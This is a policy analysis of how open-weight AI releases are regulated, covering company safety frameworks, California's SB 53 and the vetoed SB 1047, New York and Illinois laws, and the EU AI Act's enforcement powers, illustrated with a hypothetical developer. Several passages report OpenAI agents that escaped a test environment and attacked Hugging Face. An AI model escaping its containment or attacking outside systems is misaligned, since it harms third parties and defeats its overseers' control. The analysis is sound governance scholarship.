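Thinking Machines had proposed a longer series of stages two weeks before the GLM-5.3 launch. Defenders would get hosted access first, to find and patch weaknesses. The company's example is Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave a small group of trusted organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities. Vetted defenders could also fine-tune a model on the company's servers, vetted researchers could examine its internal workings, and the public would have monitored access before the weights were released. Under the proposal, "each stage should widen access only when the evidence supports it". The stages therefore have no fixed dates, and some models might never reach the last one, the release of their weights.

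Hosted fine-tuning, which Thinking Machines offers through its Tinker service, is an attractive middle stage. Users can train the model on their own data while the provider monitors them and can revoke access. The company believes this captures most of the benefits of openness, but concedes that fine-tuning allows more serious misuse than an ordinary API does. Hosted fine-tuning would not have suited Hugging Face's response team in July, because the team wanted to keep the evidence of the attack on its own servers.

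Thinking Machines acknowledges that it has not written a complete release standard. It has yet to decide what evidence would justify moving to the next stage, how to measure whether society is ready, and what should stop the process. It plans to publish stop conditions later. Until then, the company decides for itself whether the evidence supports a release.

*Beyond the Binary*, from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, proposes that national AI safety institutes, rather than developers, lead the work on risk thresholds and testing methods. Developers would open their models only as far as they had demonstrated safety. Most models could stay fully open. If a frontier model exceeded the threshold but was valuable to science, credentialed researchers could download it through a scheme like UK Biobank's, which screens the people who use its health data. Others could use the model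 in a sandbox, an isolated environment that gives them no access to the weights. The paper accepts that some future models might not fit any safe tier. The centre's *Can open-weight models ever be safe* also suggests that some weights might in future be available only to verified users.

With verified downloads, a single approved researcher could make a restricted release public by deliberately copying the file to another site or letting it leak through poor security. The sandbox avoids this because the weights never leave the host. The paper also calls for enforceable standards, but the institutes would develop thresholds and tests rather than license releases.

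### Who decides and who can change the rules

The existing company policies do reasonably well on the first two of the six tests and badly on the rest.

| Test | OpenAI | Concordia AI and Z.AI | Thinking Machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | High or Critical capability; exact scores private | Red and yellow lines, applied by holistic judgement | Not yet specified |
| Timing | Before deployment | Before release, and again after material changes | Before each widening of access |
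| Outside review | When OpenAI considers it warranted and feasible | Recommended, with full access to the weights | Four organisations tested Inkling |
| Power to refuse | Chief executive; the board can reverse the decision | The developer | The company |
| Sanction | Internal corrective action | None | None |
| Reach | OpenAI | Developers that choose to adopt it | Thinking Machines |

Developers' own frameworks have a timing advantage because developers know about a model long before anyone else does. They can test it during training, without the time pressure that the announcement would have put on an outside reviewer of Kimi K3.

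At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a designee decides. Company leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. The board is the closest thing to an independent check, but it is still part of the developer.

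Leadership also approves changes to the framework, after a recommendation from the same advisory group. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an upcoming model. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development at that level until it had specified suitable safeguards, and the company had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. On 18 August, the company said it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The new version may well be stricter, since OpenAI announced closer monitoring and earlier safeguards at the same time. However, OpenAI was drafting the rule when it already had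 the model the rule would apply to, which it could not have done if an outside authority had set the threshold.

OpenAI's framework also lets the company lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. The company must first rigorously confirm what has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

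Suppose Alder had adopted this clause and found in June that both Alder-5 and its downloadable rival were High in biology. Publishing Alder-5 would then add little risk, so Alder could easily meet that condition. It would struggle to show that its safeguards were more protective, because anyone can remove the refusals from either model once they have its weights. Read strictly, the clause would let Alder loosen the controls on a hosted model but not publish the weights, though Alder itself would decide how to interpret it.

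Competitors' releases can affect the decision even without this clause. When OpenAI's advisory group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models, and the clause's conditions do not apply to that judgment. Thinking Machines relied heavily on a similar comparison when it published Inkling, pointing out that models at least as capable in dangerous domains were already available to download.

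OpenAI's employees can report suspected violations of its framework, and the company promises to investigate and take "appropriate and proportional corrective action". Nobody outside the company can demand a penalty under the framework. The expected penalty for a violation (p × F in the deterrence formula) is therefore close to zero, unless the violation harms the company in some other way.

### Whether the policies constrain anyone

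A company that breaks a well-publicised promise may lose customers, and its staff may leave or complain in public. OpenAI's employees can request a summary of the test results and of the advisory group's recommendation on capability levels, within limits for sensitive information, so they might learn that an executive had overruled that recommendation. If Z.AI publishes a more dangerous model without a delay, journalists can hold it to the precedent it has set.

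Companies have also accepted delays for the sake of safety. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company paused internal training and held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards, and that its new requirements are slowing releases. This is OpenAI's own account, but a company in such close competition has little reason to hold back a finished product just to appear cautious.

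No developer is yet known to have permanently given up an open-weight release that it wanted to make. GPT-2, gpt-oss and GLM-5.3 were all eventually published, though the tests may have justified that each time. GPT-6.1 Astra is weaker evidence on this point because OpenAI's business does not depend on publishing the weights of its leading models. A developer that attracts users by publishing weights would lose much more by withholding them.

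Some developers have promised very little. *Beyond the Binary* reports that, as of mid-2025, Meta had released its Llama 4 models without publishing an assessment against its own framework, which did not commit it to do so. Mistral, the leading French developer, had published a framework for moderating what users type but nothing comparable on testing for dangerous capabilities. The paper also contrasts Anthropic with DeepSeek. Anthropic had flagged a potentially high risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in its hosted model Claude Opus 4, while DeepSeek's updated open-weight R1 scored higher on general benchmarks. The contrast shows that one company's caution does not limit what another releases, but it does not prove that R1 was more dangerous, because general benchmarks do not measure weapons risk.

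Some laws now make published promises enforceable, which is the best reason to expect more from these policies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is also its official framework under California's law, so departing from it could have legal consequences. But such a law can enforce only what a company has written, and companies use vague terms like "acceptable" and "sufficiently". It could also encourage vagueness, because a developer that promises less is less likely to be in breach. How much the law adds therefore depends on whether it also specifies what a framework must contain and who can change it.

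## California's SB 53 and other state laws

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is the law behind OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* and took effect at the start of 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The Act lists the subjects a framework must address, but the developer decides what to promise on each and can change those promises later.

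### Which releases the Act covers

California's SB 53, reproduced in full in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets two thresholds. A *frontier model* is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. The developer of such a model is a *large frontier developer* if its revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates include parent companies, subsidiaries and companies under the same control.

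The computing threshold excludes some of the best-known open-weight models. Meta reported that training its largest Llama 3.1 model took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, 38% of the threshold. OpenAI reported using 2.1 million chip-hours to train the larger gpt-oss model, which comes to less than a fifth of the threshold even if the chips ran at their full rated speed. SB 53 would not have required a report for either release had it been in force at the time.

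Above the threshold, the Act covers the publication of weights. To "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", and anyone who downloads the weights can do all four. Sharing a model mainly so that others can evaluate it does not count as deployment, so a developer can give it to vetted testers first.

The reporting duty applies when a developer deploys a new or substantially modified model. A developer that opened hosted access first and published the same weights later, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3, would have to report when it opened access but, on a plain reading, not again when it published the weights.

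The Act addresses "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm that the model contributes to by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping its developer's or user's control, or committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A hack in which a criminal gang closely directed an open-weight model would therefore fall outside the cyberattack category.

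Information that is already public counts towards the risk unless people can get it from a source other than an AI model. A rival's downloadable model would therefore not excuse Alder-5 in June, although it would under a marginal standard.

### What developers must do

A large developer's framework must describe how the developer sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards, and reviews their adequacy when deciding whether to deploy. It must also cover the use of outside assessors and the security of unreleased weights, among other subjects. The Act doesn't set a score at which a model becomes too dangerous or require special treatment for open weights.

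By the time it releases a model, the developer must publish a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outsiders took part. It may redact details to protect public safety or trade secrets, but must describe and justify the redactions. Alder could therefore redact the virology finding on page 61 to keep it from would-be attackers, although other researchers would have less to check.

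After release, the developer must report any "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. A developer that releases open weights may never discover an incident involving someone else's copy of the model.

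A large developer that breaks one of these duties, makes a materially false statement about its risks, or fails to follow its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state Attorney General can sue to recover the penalty.

### If Alder publishes a dangerous model

Alder has $40 million in assets, so its revenue is probably well below $500 million. Even if Alder-5 crossed the computing threshold, Alder would only have to provide a short report listing its contact details, the release date, the supported languages and output types, the intended uses and any restrictions. The report would not have to include the virology finding. Alder still could not legally lie about catastrophic risk, but the penalty clause applies only to large developers.

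Suppose a drug company with $2 billion in annual sales then buys Alder, which makes Alder a large developer. Alder retrains the model as an attacker would and finds that it gives expert-level help with a dangerous virus. It publishes an honest summary and uploads the weights at the same time. In its framework, Alder promised only that its chief executive would weigh the risks and benefits of each release, and she has done so. Alder has not violated SB 53, so the Attorney General cannot obtain a penalty under it.

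If the framework instead rules out publishing any model that scores 60 or more on the virology test, Alder has broken its own rule, because Alder-5 scored 68, and it could owe up to $1 million. If its report had given the score as 55, the false statement could add a second violation. The Act does not explain how to count violations, but the penalties are small either way. If a release is worth $500 million to a developer and the chance of having to pay is even, deterring it would take a penalty of more than $1 billion, so the state would have to prove more than 1,000 violations.

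Alder could also raise its limit from 60 to 75 on Monday and upload the weights on Tuesday. The Act gives it 30 days to publish a material change to its framework and the justification for it. A court might hold that an unpublished limit doesn't count, but Alder could avoid that argument by publishing the change on Monday too.

SB 53's penalty clause allows fines but not an order to stop a release. The Attorney General might seek such an order under California's unfair competition law, which covers unlawful business practices, by arguing that Alder was about to break its framework. He would have to know in time, and SB 53 might help because it protects employees responsible for assessing critical risks if they warn him about a specific and substantial danger. A judge who received such a warning before Tuesday could perhaps delay the release, but only if an employee was willing to come forward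 and the judge accepted an untested legal argument.

### The bill Newsom vetoed

In 2024, California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047. It would have prohibited a developer from making a covered model available to the public if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Under SB 1047, Alder's honest report could have been used as evidence against Alder. The bill did not require an agency to approve releases in advance, but it would have allowed the Attorney General to ask a court to stop one.

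SB 1047 also required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Open-source developers objected that nobody could shut down copies on other people's computers, and the legislature narrowed the rule to training and to copies and modified versions that the developer controlled. The amendment made the rule feasible, but the rule would no longer cover the copies most likely to be misused.

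A second objection concerned responsibility for modified versions. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier draft counted fine-tuning as creating a new covered model only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. The original developer would therefore have had to consider what strangers might do with small modifications, and critics expected companies to stop publishing weights as a result. Their concern was reasonable, since no developer can rule out every later use. But the rule was also meant to discourage the publication of models as dangerous as Alder-5.

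Eight of California's members of Congress intervened in the dispute over SB 1047, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. The open-source objections added to the pressure, but in his veto message he gave a different reason, that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could create a false sense of security. SB 53, which he signed a year later, also relies on a computing threshold but does not include the earlier bill's prohibition on release.

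### New York and Illinois

New York made a similar retreat. Its RAISE Act, as first passed, prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Michael Atleson, a lawyer quoted in Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, called the duty to have safeguards in place before deployment "fundamentally different" from a duty to describe risks.

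An amendment signed in March 2026 removed that deployment ban and a requirement for annual independent audits, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended Act uses California's thresholds and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require an independent third party to audit large developers' compliance, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The audits begin in 2028, a year after the rest of the law takes effect. DLA Piper (2026) notes that the auditor must also have suitable experience and access to all necessary materials.

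An auditor could discover that Alder had promised a malicious fine-tuning test and skipped it, which the public might never learn from Alder's own report. But a yearly audit could come months after the weights were published. A developer can also pass the audit and still publish a dangerous model, because the auditor checks whether the developer complied with the law.

The table sets the two newer laws beside the vetoed bill.

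| Test | SB 53 | Illinois's Act | SB 1047 (vetoed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10^26 operations; main duties above $500 million in revenue | Modelled largely on California's | A covered model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
| Timing | Report by the time of release | Audit once a year | Prohibition applied before release |
| Outside review | None required before release | Compliance audit from 2028 | Annual compliance audit |
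| Power to refuse | None | None | A court, if the Attorney General sued in time |
| Sanction | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | For the gravest violations, up to 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% |
| Reach | Developers, not hosting sites | Developers | Developers and some computing providers |

Only the Illinois Attorney General can seek that state's penalties, according to Latham & Watkins. California has since moved towards audits as well. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* describes two further laws that set standards for independent AI audits and create a state registry of auditors. As described there, neither law allows an auditor to block a release.

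### Whether Chinese developers are covered

SB 53 does not exempt foreign companies, but the large Chinese developers may not meet both thresholds. A common estimate of training computation multiplies the number of parameters used per token by the number of training tokens and by six. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens for V3, the base model for R1. That gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, roughly a thirtieth of the computation threshold.

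Kimi K3 is much larger, but its total size can be misleading because models of this type use only some of their parameters for each token. If K3 used 100 billion parameters per token, it would have had to train on about 170 trillion tokens to cross the threshold, more than eleven times as many as V3. Moonshot has not disclosed the size of its training data, so California would need evidence from inside the company. The Act requires the state's Department of Technology to consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered when it reviews the definitions each year.

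Of the four companies, only Alibaba clearly passes the revenue test, with group revenue above $100 billion a year. Z.AI reported 2024 revenue of about 312 million yuan ($43 million) in its share prospectus, so it would have needed more than tenfold growth in 2025 to count as large in 2026. DeepSeek is harder to classify because its founder also controls a hedge fund, High-Flyer, whose revenue would count under the affiliate rule. Moonshot's reported $50 billion valuation does not show whether its 2025 revenue exceeded $500 million.

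AI Law Wiki suggests that SB 53 may apply outside California, whereas New York's law is limited to activity within New York. Even if California could prove that Moonshot was a large developer, a Californian court would still need a sufficient connection between the company and the state. Paying subscribers in California would help to establish one, while a free file on Hugging Face would be a weaker basis. If California won, it could pursue Moonshot's assets in the United States, but a Chinese court would be very unlikely to enforce the penalty. Alibaba is more exposed because it has an American cloud business. The Act is close to unenforceable against a developer with no staff, customers or assets in the United States.

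### Enforcement so far

No court is known to have imposed a penalty under SB 53. The first public allegation came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied.

The Midas Project alleged further breaches in September. Forlini (2026) explains in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI's framework promised to assign each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control. The company had published no tiers for its major releases since May, but again said it was complying. If the group is right, OpenAI is legally exposed because it made a specific promise.

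SB 53's incident-reporting rule had already proved narrow. In July, OpenAI agents that had escaped a test environment attacked Hugging Face. A state emergency official told an August hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. Most of the Act's incident categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The Institute for Law & AI found it "far from clear" whether the breach triggered reporting under the California, New York or Illinois laws.

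Attorney General Rob Bonta used older laws when he sued OpenAI over the attack on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on unfair competition and public nuisance law. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state seeks court orders restricting OpenAI's conduct, the surrender of any wrongful profits, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

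The case concerns unsafe testing, not open weights, but a win for the state could strengthen the argument that a judge may stop a dangerous release as a public nuisance. Delay would be a serious problem. Bonta filed about four months after the attack, and he alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with public or redacted material. Courts can issue emergency orders within days, but they need evidence, and a developer that withheld its test results could publish the weights before the state had assembled a case.

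The attack has also increased support for a stronger law. Chen's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had asked the state to expand SB 53's safeguards. On 18 September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules, which LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes as reviving parts of SB 1047. A governor's order cannot give an agency powers that the legislature has withheld, so banning dangerous releases would probably require a new statute, which Congress could override.

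## The EU AI Act's rules on open-weight models

The European Union has gone further than California. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, lets the European Commission tell a developer to keep a model off the European market, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer that refuses. The Commission acts through its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, those that can perform many tasks. But developers do not need the Office's approval before they publish weights, so the Act stops a release only if the Office learns of a danger and intervenes in time.

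### How an open-weight model loses its exemption

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 computing operations and it can generate language, images or video. The Act calls a developer that puts a model on the market a provider. The main provision, *Article 53*, published by the European Commission, requires providers to keep technical documentation for the authorities, supply information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

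Open-source models are exempt from the documentation and information duties. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets people use, modify and distribute the model. OpenAI's gpt-oss probably qualifies because it has a standard permissive licence. Moonshot's Kimi K3 probably does not, because its licence restricts commercial use. The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence* reports that companies selling access to models need a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if their revenue exceeds $20 million a year. The exemption only saves paperwork, so losing it would have little effect on Moonshot.

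The open-source exemption does not cover systemic-risk models, the Act's category for the most capable models, even when they are fully open-source. The Act's recitals, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, state that an open-source licence is not a sufficient reason to exempt such a model.

The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. DeepSeek's V3 used about a third of the EU figure. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model used nearly four times the EU figure, but developers generally have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Kimi K3 very likely crossed the EU threshold. At 100 billion parameters per token, it would have done so after about 17 trillion training tokens, not many more than the much smaller V3 used.

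The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Developers plan their computing before a large training run, so the notice should arrive well before the model is finished. The developer can argue that its model does not belong in the class. If a developer does not notify the Commission, the Commission can itself designate the model, under a clause quoted in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*.

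| Duty | Ordinary model | Ordinary model, open-source | Systemic-risk model, open or hosted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation and information for companies building on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy and summary of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representative in the EU, for foreign developers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Notice to the Commission | No | No | Yes |
| Evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports and security | No | No | Yes |

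Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists the duties in the last row. They have no special version for open weights, and two of them do little once the weights are public. Security protects the weights from theft only until the developer publishes them, and, as under SB 53, the developer may never learn of some incidents it is supposed to report. The other two, evaluation (which must include adversarial testing) and mitigation, have to work before the developer uploads the weights.

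### The Code of Practice and the decision to release

The Act does not specify in detail how to evaluate a model or how much mitigation is enough. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail, but its safety and security chapter applies only to systemic-risk models.

A developer that signs the chapter must write a safety framework, test the model, and compare the results with risk criteria set in advance. It commits to put the model on the market only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must add safeguards and reassess the model, or withhold it. The safeguards must withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, given how the developer plans to release the model. This standard is demanding for open-weight models because no known safeguard survives determined fine-tuning. A signatory that found its model dangerous after retraining would struggle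 to justify releasing the weights.

However, the signatory makes that judgement using criteria it wrote. The chapter generally calls for outside evaluators as well, but a signatory can go without them if its model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if it looked for a qualified evaluator and found none. The signatory must send the AI Office a report on the model by the time of release, so the report could arrive on the day of the upload. The Office can disagree with the report, but the signatory does not have to wait for its opinion before releasing the model.

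Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). X signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing in 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

Non-signatories have the same duties under the Act but must show the Commission that they meet them by "alternative adequate means". *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) points out that they can also expect more information requests and more detailed questions. However, they avoid explicitly promising to release a model only if they find its risks acceptable. The Office would therefore have to hold Meta, a non-signatory, to the vaguer duty to mitigate systemic risk, which makes a breach harder to prove.

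### The AI Office's powers

The Office can demand documents and other information, and it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure and provides much of the access that a proper test of open weights requires. The Commission may ask for the weights and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It may also have the developer switch off logging, so that the developer cannot watch the test. With Alder-5's weights, the Office's experts could retrain the model as an attacker would and compare their score with Alder's.

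Under *Article 93*, the European Commission may request that a developer comply with its general duties, reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The developer can offer commitments instead, and the Commission can make them binding. A developer that ignores a request risks a fine.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same ceiling applies to a developer that ignores an information request, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. A company with turnover below €500 million therefore risks at most €15 million per fine. For Alder, which expects to gain $500 million from its release, that is a business expense even if the Commission is certain to collect. If the chance of a fine were 50%, deterring Alder would take a penalty of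 more than $1 billion, which is possible only for a company with turnover above $33 billion. Alibaba is that large, but most developers of open-weight models are not.

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" as the AI Office's first choice for checking compliance and clarifying questions, with formal powers for cases in which dialogue is not enough. The Office spent the year before August 2026 in such talks because developers already had duties that it could not yet enforce.

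There are practical reasons for this too. The unit that evaluates the most advanced models has 36 people, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. Christoph cites a report by the policy organisation Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030. The Office also has little experience of testing leading models. In May, The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reported that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a cyber model, while four or five meetings with Anthropic had produced no access to Claude Mythos. Political pressure may also encourage caution. Soares reports that President Trump threatened the EU with "a very big price" after it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law.

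Starting with talks makes sense for a hosted model, since the developer can correct the model at any point during the talks. But the developer of an open-weight model can make the talks useless in an afternoon by uploading the model's weights.

### Acting before the weights are out

Under the implementing regulation, which took effect on 10 August 2026, the Commission can act faster by ordering urgent interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. These include "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". The Commission can order them only if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, and the evidence, on first examination, points to a breach of the Act.

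In a hypothetical case, Alder-5 is above the computing threshold and Alder plans to publish it in Europe on Friday. On Monday an employee reports the model's score of 68 on the virology test through the AI Office's whistleblower tool, which is described in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission orders Alder to delay releasing the weights, demands a copy, has experts retrain it over several weeks and then requests that Alder keep the model off the market. If Alder complied, the Act would have worked as a gate.

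Alder's lawyers would point out that danger alone does not justify an interim order, because the Commission also needs an apparent breach. The most obvious breach would be a failure to mitigate systemic risk, but Alder may have followed its framework and judged the risk acceptable. The Commission would then have four days to show that this judgement was plainly inadequate.

The lawyers could also point out that the Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. On that view, Alder cannot have failed to mitigate the risks of a model it has not yet released. The Commission could answer that the duty to notify already applies during training, and that a power to prevent a release would be nearly useless if it began only after the release. The Commission's argument is stronger on common sense, though perhaps not on the text of the Act, and no court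 has ruled on the question.

The objection is much weaker if the developer has already opened hosted access, because the model is then on the market while the weights are still private. Moonshot left eleven days between opening hosted access and releasing the weights, and Z.AI planned two weeks. The Office therefore has its clearest chance to intervene in a staged release and its smallest when a developer publishes everything on the day of the announcement.

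Alder could challenge the Commission's interim power. The Act lets the Commission "request" restrictions, but the power to order them urgently appears only in the implementing regulation, which the Commission adopted under clauses about evaluations and fining procedures. A court might find that those clauses do not authorize such orders. The regulation also sets no separate fine for defying an interim order.

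Finally, the order would cover only the European market. Alder might block downloads from European addresses and publish everywhere else, which would not keep the file out of Europe. The Commission could argue that a file on a public website is available in Europe even if the site blocks European addresses, but it would have to win that argument before the upload.

Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights six days before the Office could use any formal power. By the time Z.AI held back the weights of GLM-5.3, both the general powers and the interim power were in force. There is no public sign that the Office tried to extend the delay. Z.AI may not have broken any rule, but it is hard to think of easier conditions for a first intervention, since the Office had an announced release date, a hosted model to test and a developer that had itself cited the risk of misuse.

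### Withdrawing a published model

The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, the products built on models, and the same definitions presumably apply to models. Withdrawal is meant to stop further supply, while recall is meant to get the product back from its users or have it disabled. If the Commission asked Moonshot to withdraw Kimi K3, the company could delete its download page and close its hosted service to Europeans, but it could do almost nothing to carry out a recall.

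The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* describes how copies spread through mirror sites and peer-to-peer networks, and notes that Hugging Face hosts thousands of models whose safeguards have been deliberately removed. A withdrawal could still have some effect on reputable users. A European bank running Kimi K3 on its own servers would probably look for another model, even though the Commission had asked Moonshot, not the bank, to withdraw it.

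People who modify a model usually don't take on the provider's duties. According to BDO's *Navigating the AI Act*, the Commission treats someone as the provider of a modified model if the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Removing refusals takes far less, so a person who uploads an uncensored version of Kimi K3 does not become its provider.

EU legislators seem to accept that developers cannot retrieve copies of a model after releasing its weights. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, bans AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. When users get around a system's safeguards, the regulation's recitals call only for corrective measures that are reasonable given how the developer released the system, and they explicitly mention open-source releases.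 The passage does not govern systemic-risk models, but a developer resisting a recall would certainly cite it.

### Mistral and Moonshot

The Act gives Mistral, based in Paris, and Moonshot, based in Beijing, the same duties for the same kind of model if both place it on the EU market. That means supplying it there for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether for payment or free of charge, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). If Europeans can download the model, a free upload by a company that also sells access to it almost certainly counts, though a hobbyist's upload might not. Moonshot probably first supplied Kimi K3 through hosted access, and the later upload widened access to a model already on the market.

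A developer can try to stay outside the Act by excluding the EU in its licence. The Chinese company Tencent has done this with some of its Hunyuan models, and Meta's terms for Llama 4 withhold rights from people and companies based in the EU. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer that clearly and unequivocally excludes the EU has not placed the model on the market there. If another company then builds the model into a product for Europeans, that company takes on the provider's duties.

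Such a licence keeps out law-abiding businesses but does not stop criminals from downloading the model. The developer loses European customers but avoids evaluation, notification and fines, while the danger to Europe from misuse hardly changes. The licence conditions The Indian Express reports for Kimi K3 concern revenue and branding, so Moonshot does not appear to have taken this route.

Collecting a fine would also be difficult. Under the implementing regulation, member states would enforce payment at the Commission's request, which works if the company has a bank account or office in one of them. If Kimi K3 is a systemic-risk model, Moonshot must appoint a representative in the EU, but this would give the AI Office someone to contact, not access to Moonshot's money. If Moonshot had no assets in Europe, the Commission could try to intercept payments from European customers, but it could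 expect no more help from a Chinese court than California could. Even if Moonshot paid, a €15 million fine would be about 0.03% of its reported $50 billion valuation. An open dispute with the EU might worry investors in its planned share listing more than the fine would.

| Test | Mistral | Moonshot |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | The same, though the figures are harder to check |
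| Timing | Notice during training, but no waiting period | The same |
| Outside review | Report to the Office under the Code; evaluation if the Commission orders one | Evaluation if the Commission orders one and Moonshot cooperates |
| Power to refuse | Interim order or request to restrict, both untested | The same |
| Sanction | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, collectable in France | The same ceiling, collectable only from assets in the EU |
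| Reach | The company, for the European market | Little beyond its European business |

The Office could therefore probably delay a Mistral release, since Mistral has signed the Code and could not easily ignore an order from Brussels. But a delay would matter least for Mistral's models. The Centre for Future Generations estimates that they are 6 to 12 months behind the leading American and Chinese systems, so a would-be attacker could usually download something better.

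The Commission also wants Mistral to succeed. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, told 24 Chasa that the company's newly released model was a sign that Europe was catching up (*Български компании ще могат да участват и в гигафабриките за AI*). She is responsible for both enforcing the Act and promoting European AI. Blocking the flagship product of Europe's leading developer would therefore be a difficult decision for her, though she may still enforce the Act strictly.

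### What the Office had done by December 2026

The Office sent its first formal information requests in late August 2026. According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, about 10 requests to developers of the most advanced models concerned safety, and about 20 concerned copyright and training data. The Office enclosed guidance on how outsiders should evaluate the models. Mondaq reports that the safety questions also covered how developers monitor models already on the market. A developer of open weights can answer the monitoring questions only for its own service.

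On 11 September, after the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesperson said that "in extreme cases" the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall over specific incidents before. The OpenAI incidents involved hosted models, which can feasibly be recalled.

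Virkkunen confirmed in October that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received binding requests, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). She did not name the Chinese companies or say publicly whether they had to answer the safety questions or the copyright ones. Since nearly all leading Chinese models have open weights, these requests are probably the Office's first formal approach to developers of such models. In the same interview, she said a company should not put its own system on the market if it considers the system very dangerous, which leaves the first decision with the company.

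As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that the Commission had ordered an evaluation of an open-weight model, restricted or withdrawn one, or fined the developer of one.

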